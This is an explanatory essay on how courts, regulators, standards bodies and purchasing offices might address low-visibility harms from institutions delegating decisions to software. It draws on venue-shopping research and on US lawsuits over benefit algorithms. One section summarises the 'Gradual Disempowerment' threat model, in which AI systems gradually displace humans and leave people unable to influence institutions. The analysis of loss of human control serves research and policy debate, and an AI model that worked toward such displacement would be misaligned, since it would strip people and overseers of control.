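# Venue shifting to courts, agencies and standards bodies for low-salience AI risks

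## What venue shifting means and which AI harms it is meant for

Venue shifting, or venue shopping, means taking an issue to a different institution in the hope of a better hearing. A venue is any institution with the authority to make binding or authoritative decisions on the issue, such as a legislature, a court or a regulator. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) described venue shifting as a way for an issue to win official attention without drawing in an ever larger public. The idea is relevant to AI harms that build up as institutions hand one decision after another to software, without a disaster that would bring them before a parliament. Courts, regulators, standards bodies and government purchasing offices might be able to deal with such harms even if most voters don't know about them.

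An invented but ordinary case shows this kind of harm. A regional benefits office with a backlog of claims buys a tool that scores each claim for how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. At first caseworkers read every claim and treat the score as one more document in the file. In the second year the office pays low-scoring claims unread and requires caseworkers to write a justification whenever they overrule a high score. Overruling takes twenty minutes and agreeing takes one, so they mostly agree. In the fourth year the office stops replacing caseworkers who retire. By then some claimants have lost money the office owed them, but each got a letter that looked like the office's usual letters, and none knows about the others.

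A legislator would find no single event to act on in those four years. Each step was within the office's ordinary powers and budget, no minister announced it, and the backlog people had complained about went down. Real tools of this sort are already in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a report on British attitudes, lists software that assesses eligibility for benefits, cancer risk or loan repayment, and notes that all three are less visible in public discussion than police facial recognition.

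### How an issue stays out of view, and how it gets out

Punctuated-equilibrium theory offers an explanation of why such an arrangement can run undisturbed for years. According to the theory, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones based the theory on eight issues they followed through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse.

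The theory starts from the scarcity of attention in government. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, take this idea from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which holds that people and organisations make choices under tight limits on what they can consider. A legislature or a president can take up only a few matters at a time, so small communities of specialists handle thousands of others in parallel, with little outside attention. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, gives a rough ratio of 99 issues ignored for every one that decision-makers focus on.

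In this theory, a policy monopoly exists when a single interest dominates one of these communities. It consists of an institutional structure, which makes the policy and limits who can take part, and a supporting idea called the policy image. The policy image is how people commonly understand and describe the issue, and it mixes fact with feeling. Civilian nuclear power once had an image of economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents attached images of danger and environmental damage to it, the monopoly began to break down. Insiders can often keep outsiders away without winning an argument. Cairney describes how they present a problem as largely solved, with only the implementation left, and then as dull or too technical for non-experts. The scoring tool in the benefits office has this kind of image, because people understand it as an IT upgrade.

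As long as the people it excludes stay indifferent, the specialist community usually absorbs pressure for change. When it fails to, small changes set off larger ones. Baumgartner and colleagues give American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They decline to say which of the three rises drove the others. They think minor events can add up to such a burst over time, without one great shock. So gradual delegation might one day reach the top of the political agenda without a disaster, though nobody can use the theory to predict when.

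An issue can escape a monopoly through mobilisation or venue shopping. In mobilisation, the insiders lose their hold as more people take an interest. In venue shopping, challengers take the issue to an institution that the insiders do not control. This can work because each venue has its own language and participants, and several can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at once. The benefits ministry may see an IT upgrade where a judge sees an official's failure to decide and a data protection authority sees the unlawful use of personal records. Baumgartner and Jones write that a change of venue can bring dramatic policy reversals in issues that had belonged to specialists, and that institutions set up during the upheaval tend to outlast the public's interest in it.

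This is difficult to apply to harms that nobody notices. In the theory's central account, as Cairney summarises it, policy changes when rising attention, a shift of venue and a new image of the issue reinforce one another. Anyone who hopes to shift venues without public attention is relying on only part of that process to produce the same change.

### Three layers of harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that piecemeal delegation could matter on the largest scale. Economies, cultures and states serve human wants imperfectly, but better than they might. The paper attributes this partly to explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, but more to the implicit control people have because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them tolerably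 content. Clerks can also use some discretion in applying rigid rules, and can balk at an order. If software takes over the work, citizens keep their votes but lose this implicit control.

This process can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions perfectly. Firms and agencies automate because their competitors do or because it is cheaper. Losses of human influence in one domain then spread to others, as when companies that profit from automation spend the profits on shaping policy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process ends with humanity unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

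Gradual delegation harm is the loss of human judgment, recourse or influence that builds up as institutions hand decisions to software one at a time. The term leaves open whether the process ends in catastrophe. The harm has three layers, which can occur separately.

Wrong decisions about individuals, such as stopping a claimant's benefit or refusing an applicant a loan, are the easiest AI harms to see because each has a victim, a date and a decision letter. The victim often has a right of appeal.

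An institution can lose human judgment without there being a victim. If the scoring tool makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, wrong decisions become rarer, but the office steadily loses the people who could notice that a rule gives an absurd result in an unusual case, make an exception, or refuse to go along.

When this happens in a great many institutions at once, people lose influence across society. In the milder of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues sketch for the state, elections and oversight boards continue, crime falls and public services improve. But AI systems do much of the work of drafting, interpreting and carrying out the law, and citizens are less able to change how the state is run.

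The case for the society-wide loss rests on a contested forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A reader who rejects that assumption can still accept the other two layers, which require only software already in offices. Researchers also disagree about whether the gradual path stays gradual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control with no single agent behind it and no single defining event, but in its account the damage accumulates until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues needs no trigger. This difference matters less for politics than it seems to, because a trigger that comes after society has lost its resilience would mobilise the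 public too late.

Much of what a court or regulator could supply is rules that require human oversight of critical decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They allow that stopgaps may be important steps towards more durable solutions.

### Which parts of AI voters notice

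AI as a whole is a prominent political issue in late 2026. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 American adults that October, 35% named it among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). It stood well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). The economy, health care and Iran also led Gallup's list, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January but found that no other issue had gained as much importance over the preceding year. But in April, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) included AI and data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to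 voters.

Salience is how much an issue matters to ordinary voters compared with other issues. Agreement is a poor guide to it, because a demand that nearly everyone shares can still decide very few votes. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, also in the EconoTimes report, 91% of adults called guardrails on AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

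Voters mostly notice effects of AI that they can see or expect to feel. Data centers come first. The same Quinnipiac poll found 72% against building one in their community, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, 49%, but Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also describes a cause that unites otherwise divided voters. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches at Quinnipiac's business school, explained the pattern: “AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address.” Jobs and privacy are also concerns. In June, 71% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. In Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*,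 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* sorts voters' descriptions of AI into groups, including threats to jobs (5%), potential for abuse (3%) and data centers (1%). It lists no group for delegation inside institutions, such as software that decides about benefits or loans. This is only weak evidence that the issue has low salience, because data centers drew just 1% despite being a leading issue of the campaign.

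Better evidence comes from a British survey that asked people directly what they had heard of. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that, of 3,513 UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI being used for welfare benefits. Few respondents can ever have sat in a driverless car, while software was already assessing benefit claims, so awareness evidently follows press coverage more than use. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* dates the fieldwork to October and November 2024, and more people will have heard of such tools by now. But the gap was more than seventy points, and people who have heard of a tool are still far from voting on it.

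People affected by AI decisions also cannot count on others to recognise their objections. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which welfare recipients rejected AI-supported decisions significantly more often than other people did, even when the system promised faster processing. The others overestimated how far recipients would trust the system, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A campaign on behalf of claimants would have to begin by correcting that mistake. It would not face a hostile public, though public support for regulation is not yet organised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of people in the British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

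### The four quiet venues

A venue that gets little public attention can act before that support becomes active. Four kinds of venue matter for delegation to software, and they differ in who may bring matters to them, what they can order and how much outsiders can see.

A court hears people with a sufficient legal stake in a decision and, in some countries, associations that sue on their behalf. In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully and can strike down its decision and send it back. In a private lawsuit, a judge can award damages or forbid a practice. Courts are the most open of the four venues because they mostly sit in public and publish their reasons. *The costs and benefits of American policy making venues* argues from an environmental dispute in the Pacific Northwest that courts can include more of the public than other venues do.

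Each sectoral regulator supervises a field, such as consumer credit, employment or personal data. Anyone affected can usually complain for free, but the regulator chooses which complaints to pursue. It can also open its own inquiries. Its statute may allow it to demand documents, impose fines or order a firm to stop using a system. Specialist lawyers and the trade press follow its decisions, but the wider public hears only about the occasional large fine.

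Standards bodies work through committees of technical experts, many of whom come from the companies that will have to apply the standards. Outsiders can comment on drafts or seek a seat if they have the time and can pay for travel. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law or contract refers to it. Under EU law, for example, those who follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. Hardly anyone outside the industry follows this work, and theorists of quiet politics argue that such obscurity favours organised business.

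A government purchasing office is the hardest of the four venues for a citizen to approach, because there is usually no procedure for doing so. Officials, or the politicians above them, must themselves decide to put conditions into a tender. The office can then require a vendor to keep records of how its software reached each result, or to leave the final decision to a person, and it can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not agree. The tender documents are often public, but mostly other vendors read them.

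## What studies of venue shopping found about change without public attention

Political scientists have mostly studied venue shopping by reconstructing past policy changes one at a time, and have rarely set out to test whether an issue can advance while the public stays indifferent. But their case studies usually show who moved the issue, which institution took it up, and roughly when newspapers and voters began to pay attention.

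Public attention and public opinion can change at different times, since a campaign can draw a lot of attention while most people still disagree with it.

### American nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power in the United States is the founding case. Baumgartner and Jones coded entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, and in *The New York Times*. They also used records of congressional business, a directory of associations, share prices and regulatory data. To distinguish changes in attention from changes in the problem itself, they collected figures on the underlying problem, which they called reality checks. They presented the data as trends over time, without complex statistics. Such trends can show which change came first, but not which one caused the others.

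At first, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held nearly all the authority over nuclear power. The commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and the committee handled the subject for both houses of Congress. Labour unions challenged the commission's construction permit for a reactor near Detroit on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In the later 1960s local groups began to intervene in licensing hearings, where they raised the effects of radiation and heated cooling water. Minnesota tried to set stricter radiation limits than the commission's, but the federal courts held that the state had no power to do so.

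The courts became a more useful venue in 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the commission had to weigh each proposed plant's economic and technical benefits against its environmental costs, as Resources reported. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, after which several committees could take up the subject. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Challengers therefore gained a hearing from licensing boards and judges before they gained much from Congress or the states.

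The public took an interest during these years. The Calvert Cliffs ruling applied the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970 amid growing concern about pollution. The unions had no such statute in 1961. A speaker quoted in Resources in 1971 said that “every plant seems to be drawn into public controversy” and that the public now insisted on being consulted.

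Public opinion about the reactors themselves changed later. According to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be too cheap to meter, and two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous. National polls suggest that opinion changed more slowly, since supporters of new plants generally outnumbered opponents until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By then, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. This sequence is the strongest support for quiet venues in the nuclear case, because the industry stopped growing before a majority turned against it.

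It is less clear how much the new venues contributed to that. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary in the late 1970s, held administrators and intervening groups largely responsible for delays that put utilities off nuclear power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*. But Schlesinger was promoting a bill to speed up licensing, so he had a reason to emphasize delays. Reactors had also become far more expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

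*Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) compares antinuclear lawsuits in the 1970s in the United States, West Germany, France and Sweden. Opponents sued often in every country but Sweden, but litigation became a critical factor in changing national policy only in West Germany. French opponents, like the West Germans, aimed almost all their suits at the state, but without the same effect. In the United States, lawsuits seem to have delayed particular plants and made procedures more open, while the larger changes came from Congress, the states and the utilities.

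### Pesticides and tobacco

Public attention to pesticides came before the change of venue. In 1957, when most people associated pesticides with progress, the Department of Agriculture began spraying almost the whole American South from the air to eradicate the fire ant. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* became a bestseller in 1962. The Environmental Defense Fund, which went to court over the insecticide DDT, was not founded until 1967. In 1970, after the issue had been in the news for most of a decade, the federal government moved pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture to the new Environmental Protection Agency, which was more sympathetic to critics of pesticides. The agency banned most uses of DDT two years later.

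Hudson, a Quebec town of a few thousand people, restricted lawn pesticides in 1991, before larger venues in Canada acted, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld its bylaw ten years later. In *The “Mouse That Roared”*, a study of Canadian pesticide politics, Pralle (2006) argues that to redefine an issue, campaigners have to change both its image and the principles by which people judge it. For example, they might shift the question from whether a product has been proved harmful to whether anyone needs to take the risk. Town councils can adopt such a principle before people elsewhere in the country have heard of it, but Pralle treats acceptance by both the public and policymakers as part of the process.

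Public opinion had turned against tobacco well before the American states sued the manufacturers. Baumgartner and Jones write that by the 1980s many Americans thought of smoking as unhealthy and dirty, whereas three decades earlier they had thought it glamorous. But individual smokers kept losing in court, largely because juries held them responsible for their own habit. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, got around that defence by arguing that the state had never chosen to smoke but had paid to treat poor people whom smoking had made ill.

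Other attorneys general copied the argument, and in 1998 the manufacturers settled with 46 states. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, trace most of the action on tobacco to Moore's legal theories. They say the settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended billboard advertising. A national tobacco bill had failed in the Senate a few months earlier. The lawsuits therefore made up for a blocked legislature, but the public already knew the issue well, so they are weak evidence that a lawsuit can make up for a lack of public interest.

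### Canadian forests

Sarah Pralle also studied Canadian environmental groups that took their campaign against logging abroad. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003) broadly supports the theory but finds that the choice of venue was less calculated than earlier studies had assumed. Groups experimented, chose venues that suited their organisational needs and identity, and changed venues when their understanding of the problem changed. For example, a group that begins to see an old forest as a global concern has a reason to campaign abroad, even if a provincial ministry might have given it more.

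The forest campaign drew wide public attention. Stefanick's *Baby Stumpy and the War in the Woods* reports that police arrested more than 800 people in the summer of 1993 for blocking a logging road at Clayoquot Sound on Vancouver Island. Campaigners then toured Canada and Europe with the stump of a 390-year-old red cedar, and numerous boycotts followed. Attention grew as the campaign moved abroad, and the campaign needed it, because a boycott works only if customers know about it. Pralle's later book, *Branching Out Digging In*, contrasts this widening conflict with forest politics in northern California, where participants tried to keep the dispute local.

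Pralle's finding about organisational needs implies that some advocacy groups will pass over quiet venues even when they could achieve the most there. A group that depends on donations and volunteers needs fights that its supporters can see. Commenting on a draft technical standard for three years may do more for benefit claimants than a march would, but it gives the group little to put in a fundraising letter.

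### Scotland's smoking ban

Venue shopping is easy in the United States, where courts, states and congressional committees have overlapping authority. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, point out that unitary parliamentary systems seem to offer fewer alternative venues. Scotland gained a new venue in 1999, when its own parliament opened.

For *Using Devolution to Set the Agenda?* (2007), Cairney studied official reports and, between 2003 and 2006, interviewed ministers, members of the Scottish Parliament and campaign groups. Participants gave two competing accounts of why Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places.

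In one account, moving the issue to a new venue forced the government to act. Scottish civil servants would not discuss a ban with campaigners, saying that workplace safety was the UK government's responsibility. The campaign group ASH Scotland and sympathetic members of parliament therefore presented smoking as a matter of public health, which the Scottish Parliament did control. In February 2004 an opposition member, Stewart Maxwell, introduced a bill that covered only premises serving food. He avoided publicly mentioning workplaces in case someone challenged the bill in court. The parliament's health committee took 323 written submissions, met seven times and came to favour a wider ban.

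Ministers learned of this early, because the deputy health minister met the committee's Labour members before its sessions. Jack McConnell, who led the Scottish government, had rejected legislation in January 2004, but his government announced a full ban by the end of the year. One of Cairney's interviewees said the tobacco and leisure lobbies had not realised how much momentum was building in the committee. This is an advantage of a quiet venue, since opponents may arrive too late.

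In the other account, the parliament was much less important. Since 2000, ministers had described their voluntary agreement with the leisure industry as a step towards legislation if it failed, and the ban followed from that position. Each side had an interest in taking the credit, and Cairney combines the two accounts. Both include a shift in public opinion, sympathetic media, changing party positions and the example of Ireland, which had introduced its own ban. The government said in its 2004 policy paper on tobacco, *A Breath of Fresh Air for Scotland*, that a law would be truly effective only if it reflected public opinion. In *The Unwelcome Guest* (2025), a republished history of the campaign, ASH Scotland thanks the majority of Scots for their support.

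The venue shift in Scotland therefore coincided with public attention. The new parliament probably affected the date and scope of the ban, which at the time went further than the UK government would accept for England, but nearly everyone had an opinion on the subject.

### Migration officials in Europe

European migration policy is the clearest case of change without public attention, and the officials in charge moved the issue themselves. Guiraudon (2000), in *European Integration and Migration Policy*, sought to explain the timing, form and content of European cooperation on migration and asylum since the early 1980s. Governments wanted tighter controls, but national high courts, other ministries and organisations that helped migrants obstructed them, so the governments moved the work to European bodies. A conference version of the article, Guiraudon (1999), describes these forums as “largely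 intergovernmental and secretive”.

*The development of the EU asylum policy* (Kaunert and Léonard, 2012) summarises how moving asylum and migration policy to the EU level helped the officials in Guiraudon's account. The European Court of Justice had no power over these areas under the Maastricht Treaty and only limited power under the later Amsterdam Treaty. Interior ministries no longer had to bargain with labour and social affairs ministries. Charities and campaign groups were organised nationally and found it hard to follow what happened in Brussels.

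Immigration drew public attention later. Guiraudon's memo in *The European Union and the New Constitution*, from about 2004, describes it as a highly salient issue at the top of the agenda of European summits, after leaders had earlier left it to bureaucrats. She links the change to the attacks of September 2001 and the success of anti-immigration parties in several countries.

Her memo also gives an idea of what attention added. Before and after the change, governments agreed on databases and informal cooperation much faster than on directives that required new national laws. One database, Eurodac, has held the fingerprints of the EU's asylum seekers since 2003. Attention sped up some measures, such as a database of visa applicants that Germany demanded after the attacks. But in this case the quiet work had more lasting results than the public summit in Seville in June 2002, where heads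 of government focused on illegal migration and produced nothing of substance on harmonising their laws.

A claimants' group cannot simply copy the method. The officials already had the authority to make policy and wanted to escape the courts, whereas people who object to a benefits office's software usually want a court to restrain the officials. Guiraudon's case shows that policy can change a great deal without public attention when insiders want it to, but it gives outsiders much less reason to expect success. An agency that wants to automate its decisions without interference could also use the same technique.

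The officials did not keep control of the venue they had chosen. Kaunert and Léonard examined the EU asylum laws adopted after 1999 and found that, on the whole, they raised legal standards for asylum seekers. One directive, for instance, created a common status for people who need protection but do not qualify as refugees, and recognised persecution by groups other than states. Kaunert and Léonard argue that changes to the EU's institutions as a whole had made its asylum venue more liberal. They measured only the rights of people who had managed to apply for asylum, and deliberately left aside whether border controls stop others from applying, so Guiraudon may still be right about those controls.

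### Whether a quiet venue is enough

The theory's own evidence is the main difficulty for a strategy that avoids public attention. According to *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, Baumgartner and Jones found that dramatic policy changes generally went with heightened government attention to an issue, or with more attention in a venue not previously involved. Baumgartner and colleagues go further and call access to the high political agenda "a precondition for major policy punctuations". If they are right, a court or regulator may start a change by bringing a problem into the open, but the change cannot go through without wider attention. The history of nuclear power and the Scottish ban both fit this view.

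The best reply, based on the second half of that finding, is that attention in a newly involved venue need not be public. A few judges, inspectors or committee members may work on a problem for months without any newspaper reporting it. European migration policy before 2001 is an example.

Research on budgets gives some support to the idea that large policy changes can happen without public attention. Baumgartner and colleagues studied yearly changes in 60 categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2003. They found many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more very large ones than a bell curve would contain. Their model implies that such jumps should occur at every level of government and be more pronounced in narrow programmes than in broad areas of spending. Few voters follow narrow programmes, so some of the jumps probably happened without the public noticing. But the budget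 figures do not measure public attention, and an increase in spending differs from a limit on what an agency may do.

A major punctuation is also a very demanding standard. A court could make one benefits office read every claim again, or a regulator could make one lender explain its refusals, without a large change in national policy. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that specialist communities make small adjustments all the time. They also cite research in which opponents learn from years of dealing with each other and agree on important changes. The studies therefore give reason to expect quiet venues to produce specific duties for particular institutions, but much less reason to expect these venues to reverse a general movement towards automation.

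All these conclusions rest on a small and skewed set of cases. Baumgartner's *Supplemental Reading List* (2014) for a graduate course has six works under venue shopping: the founding article, three works by Pralle, and the articles by Guiraudon and Cairney. In *Shopping or Specialization?*, Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015) observe that researchers have typically analysed a single group or campaign. Researchers usually pick a campaign because something changed. A group that complained to a regulator about an obscure problem, achieved nothing and dissolved would probably never appear in this literature, so the published cases make venue shopping look more effective than it is.

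The same habit may also have led political scientists to miss some successes. They would have had little reason to study a case in which a regulator corrected a practice before anyone outside the trade had heard of it. Nobody knows which of the two omissions is larger.

Studies that cover many groups avoid part of this problem, but they measure where advocates go rather than what they achieve. *Shopping in the political arena* reports a survey of charter-school advocates in three American states. Most preferred venues that were already working on their issue, and limited resources restricted how many venues they approached. This pattern disadvantages problems that no institution has yet taken up. PoliSciData's *Lobbying Across Branches* summarises a study of lobbying across four policymaking processes in California. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were significantly more likely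 to mobilise again when the issue moved to another institution, and public interest groups were especially ready to do so. A change of venue can therefore give the losing side a second chance, whether it supports or opposes the policy.

In an older statistical study, the second of the two *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson compared the output of American political institutions with Gallup's record of what the public called the country's most important problem. Institutional friction, meaning how hard it is to get a decision through an institution, accounted for most of the difference in how closely that output followed public priorities. The comparison shows that institutions can act on priorities that differ from the public's, but it does not show what they do about problems that hardly any respondent would name.

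No quantitative study since 2020 appears to have tested whether courts and agencies change policy on such issues while attention stays low. A fair test would start from a list of complaints and lawsuits, including failed ones, rather than a list of reforms. For each case, it would track press coverage, public concern and the outcome over several years.

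## How people have challenged automated government decisions in court

Courts are the only low-profile venue that a single injured person can force to respond. Nebraska decided to cut the funding for Nicholas Bessey's home care by 35% after assessing him with a new algorithmic tool, although his condition had not improved. In a lawsuit backed by four nonprofit groups, he claims that the state gave no reason for the cut and relied on secret criteria. Elizabeth Edwards, one of the lawyers, says in the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, “A Medicaid agency cannot evade their responsibilities through the use of an algorithm.” Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has produced several of the best-documented cases.

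Lawyers also value lawsuits for the information they uncover. An agency can ignore a complaint, but once sued it usually has to hand over documents, and its officials may have to testify. Idaho called its formula for setting disabled people's budgets a trade secret until a lawsuit forced the state to reveal it, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case. A judge also doesn't need to consider how many voters care about an issue. Idaho's programme served about 3,600 people, too few to worry most politicians in a statewide election.

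American claimants usually rely on due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give welfare recipients timely notice, reasons and a hearing before it stops their benefits. For *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues interviewed lawyers who had applied this rule to software. The lawyers argued that people cannot contest a cut nobody has explained, and that a formula can be so unreliable that it is arbitrary. Some also used statutes that require an agency to announce a new policy and take comments before adopting it.

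### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care Arkansas would pay for when disabled or elderly people needed help bathing, dressing or eating. From that January, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but software sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 with no change in his condition. In May 2016, the state's Department of Human Services found that the new method had cut hours for 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for those affected.

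Legal Aid first sued in federal court on behalf of a 90-year-old woman. In October 2016, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled that her notice lacked a sufficient explanation of why her hours were being cut, and the department rewrote its notices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. Marshall did not ask for a full account of how the algorithm worked, and the department kept using it.

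The litigation revealed how little the department knew about its own tool. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. The department admitted that it had lost the data behind each group's hours. At the federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The Markup (2020) reported that advocates also discovered the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

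In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court. They alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, but they challenged it on procedural grounds, arguing that the department had not told the public what it was changing. Within two weeks a judge had protected the seven from further cuts. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for them and barred the formula for every recipient until the department adopted it properly, because the public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change, according to the department's summary in *Court Ordered Information*.

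The department then tried to adopt the algorithm properly, starting with an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, though the Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order by five votes to two. The department next took public comments, held five hearings and issued a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and the department could lawfully use the algorithm again.

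The ban had also done some harm. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for the department to award them any hours of care. The head of a regional agency for older people agreed that the algorithm had wrongly cut people's care, but he said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that the ban had kept others from getting help that would keep them out of nursing homes.

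Removing the algorithm for good took political pressure. Kevin De Liban, who led the lawsuits, recalls in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that his team held workshops across the state, made videos that at least 30,000 people saw, and worked with journalists on a three-part television series. He writes that a court threw out the algorithm, but the ban lasted only until the department had followed the correct procedure. His claim that the legislature told the state to get rid of the algorithm fits the record better. Two legislative committees recommended against the new rules after hearing from recipients, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That December, lawmakers approved a different method, which the department began using in January 2019. Officials had already said they were working on a replacement, but by then they had been under pressure for more than two years.

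The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms, and it found 30% of recipients ineligible for any care, according to De Liban's account of the later years, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The department cut some people's care even though they had appealed in time to keep their benefits. Legal Aid sued again, this time naming officials personally, because a state is generally immune from claims for damages. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, and the state settled seven years after the first cuts. It paid $460,000 and agreed to improve notices and appeals for all roughly 11,000 people then enrolled, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices Update* (2019), the lawyers suspected that many more people were short of care and either had not appealed or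 did not know that help was available.

### Idaho's budget tool

The Idaho claimants won nearly every ruling, but fourteen years after they sued, there was still no lawful tool for setting their budgets. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012, after the state had cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages, and software used the answers to calculate a budget. For one plaintiff, known as K.C., the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. After further adjustments, it set the maximum the state would spend on her that year.

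The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built this tool. Officials began with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 of them. One of the faulty records gave one person a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never counted how many, and they had not recalculated the tool every year as they knew they should. Staff had previously reviewed some budgets by hand and raised 62% of them, but the state abolished these reviews. The 62% figure does not measure the tool's overall accuracy, because people with the worst results were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

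The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it took people's benefits away arbitrarily, which violated due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to give reasons when it refused to raise a budget, and to find each person a competent helper for an appeal. A manager testified that officials had always meant to test the tool but stopped on legal advice while the case was running, so the lawsuit delayed some of the repairs it sought.

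In January 2017 the court approved a settlement under which the state would replace the tool, ideally within two years. The state chose an assessment whose publisher would not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. A magistrate judge found that this secrecy violated due process, as the ACLU of Idaho reported, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the judge held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, though he acknowledged its serious efforts. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the court oversee the work. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the state as back where it started.

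While the old tool remained in use, the settlement let the claimants return to their earlier budgets if those were higher. The ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, lists its status as "Won". But in 2026 the legislature cut $21.8 million from the coming year's state payments to the firms that care for many of the claimants. *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (Idaho Capital Sun, 2026) reports that some lawmakers argued a 2022 pay rise had been meant to accompany the new tool, which had never arrived because of the court order.

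### False debts in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million fraud-detection system, and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) explains how the system went wrong. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who had truthfully reported a week without pay appeared to have lied. It then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people no longer used. If the person didn't reply within ten days, the software made a finding of fraud with no human involvement, and the agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to 400%.

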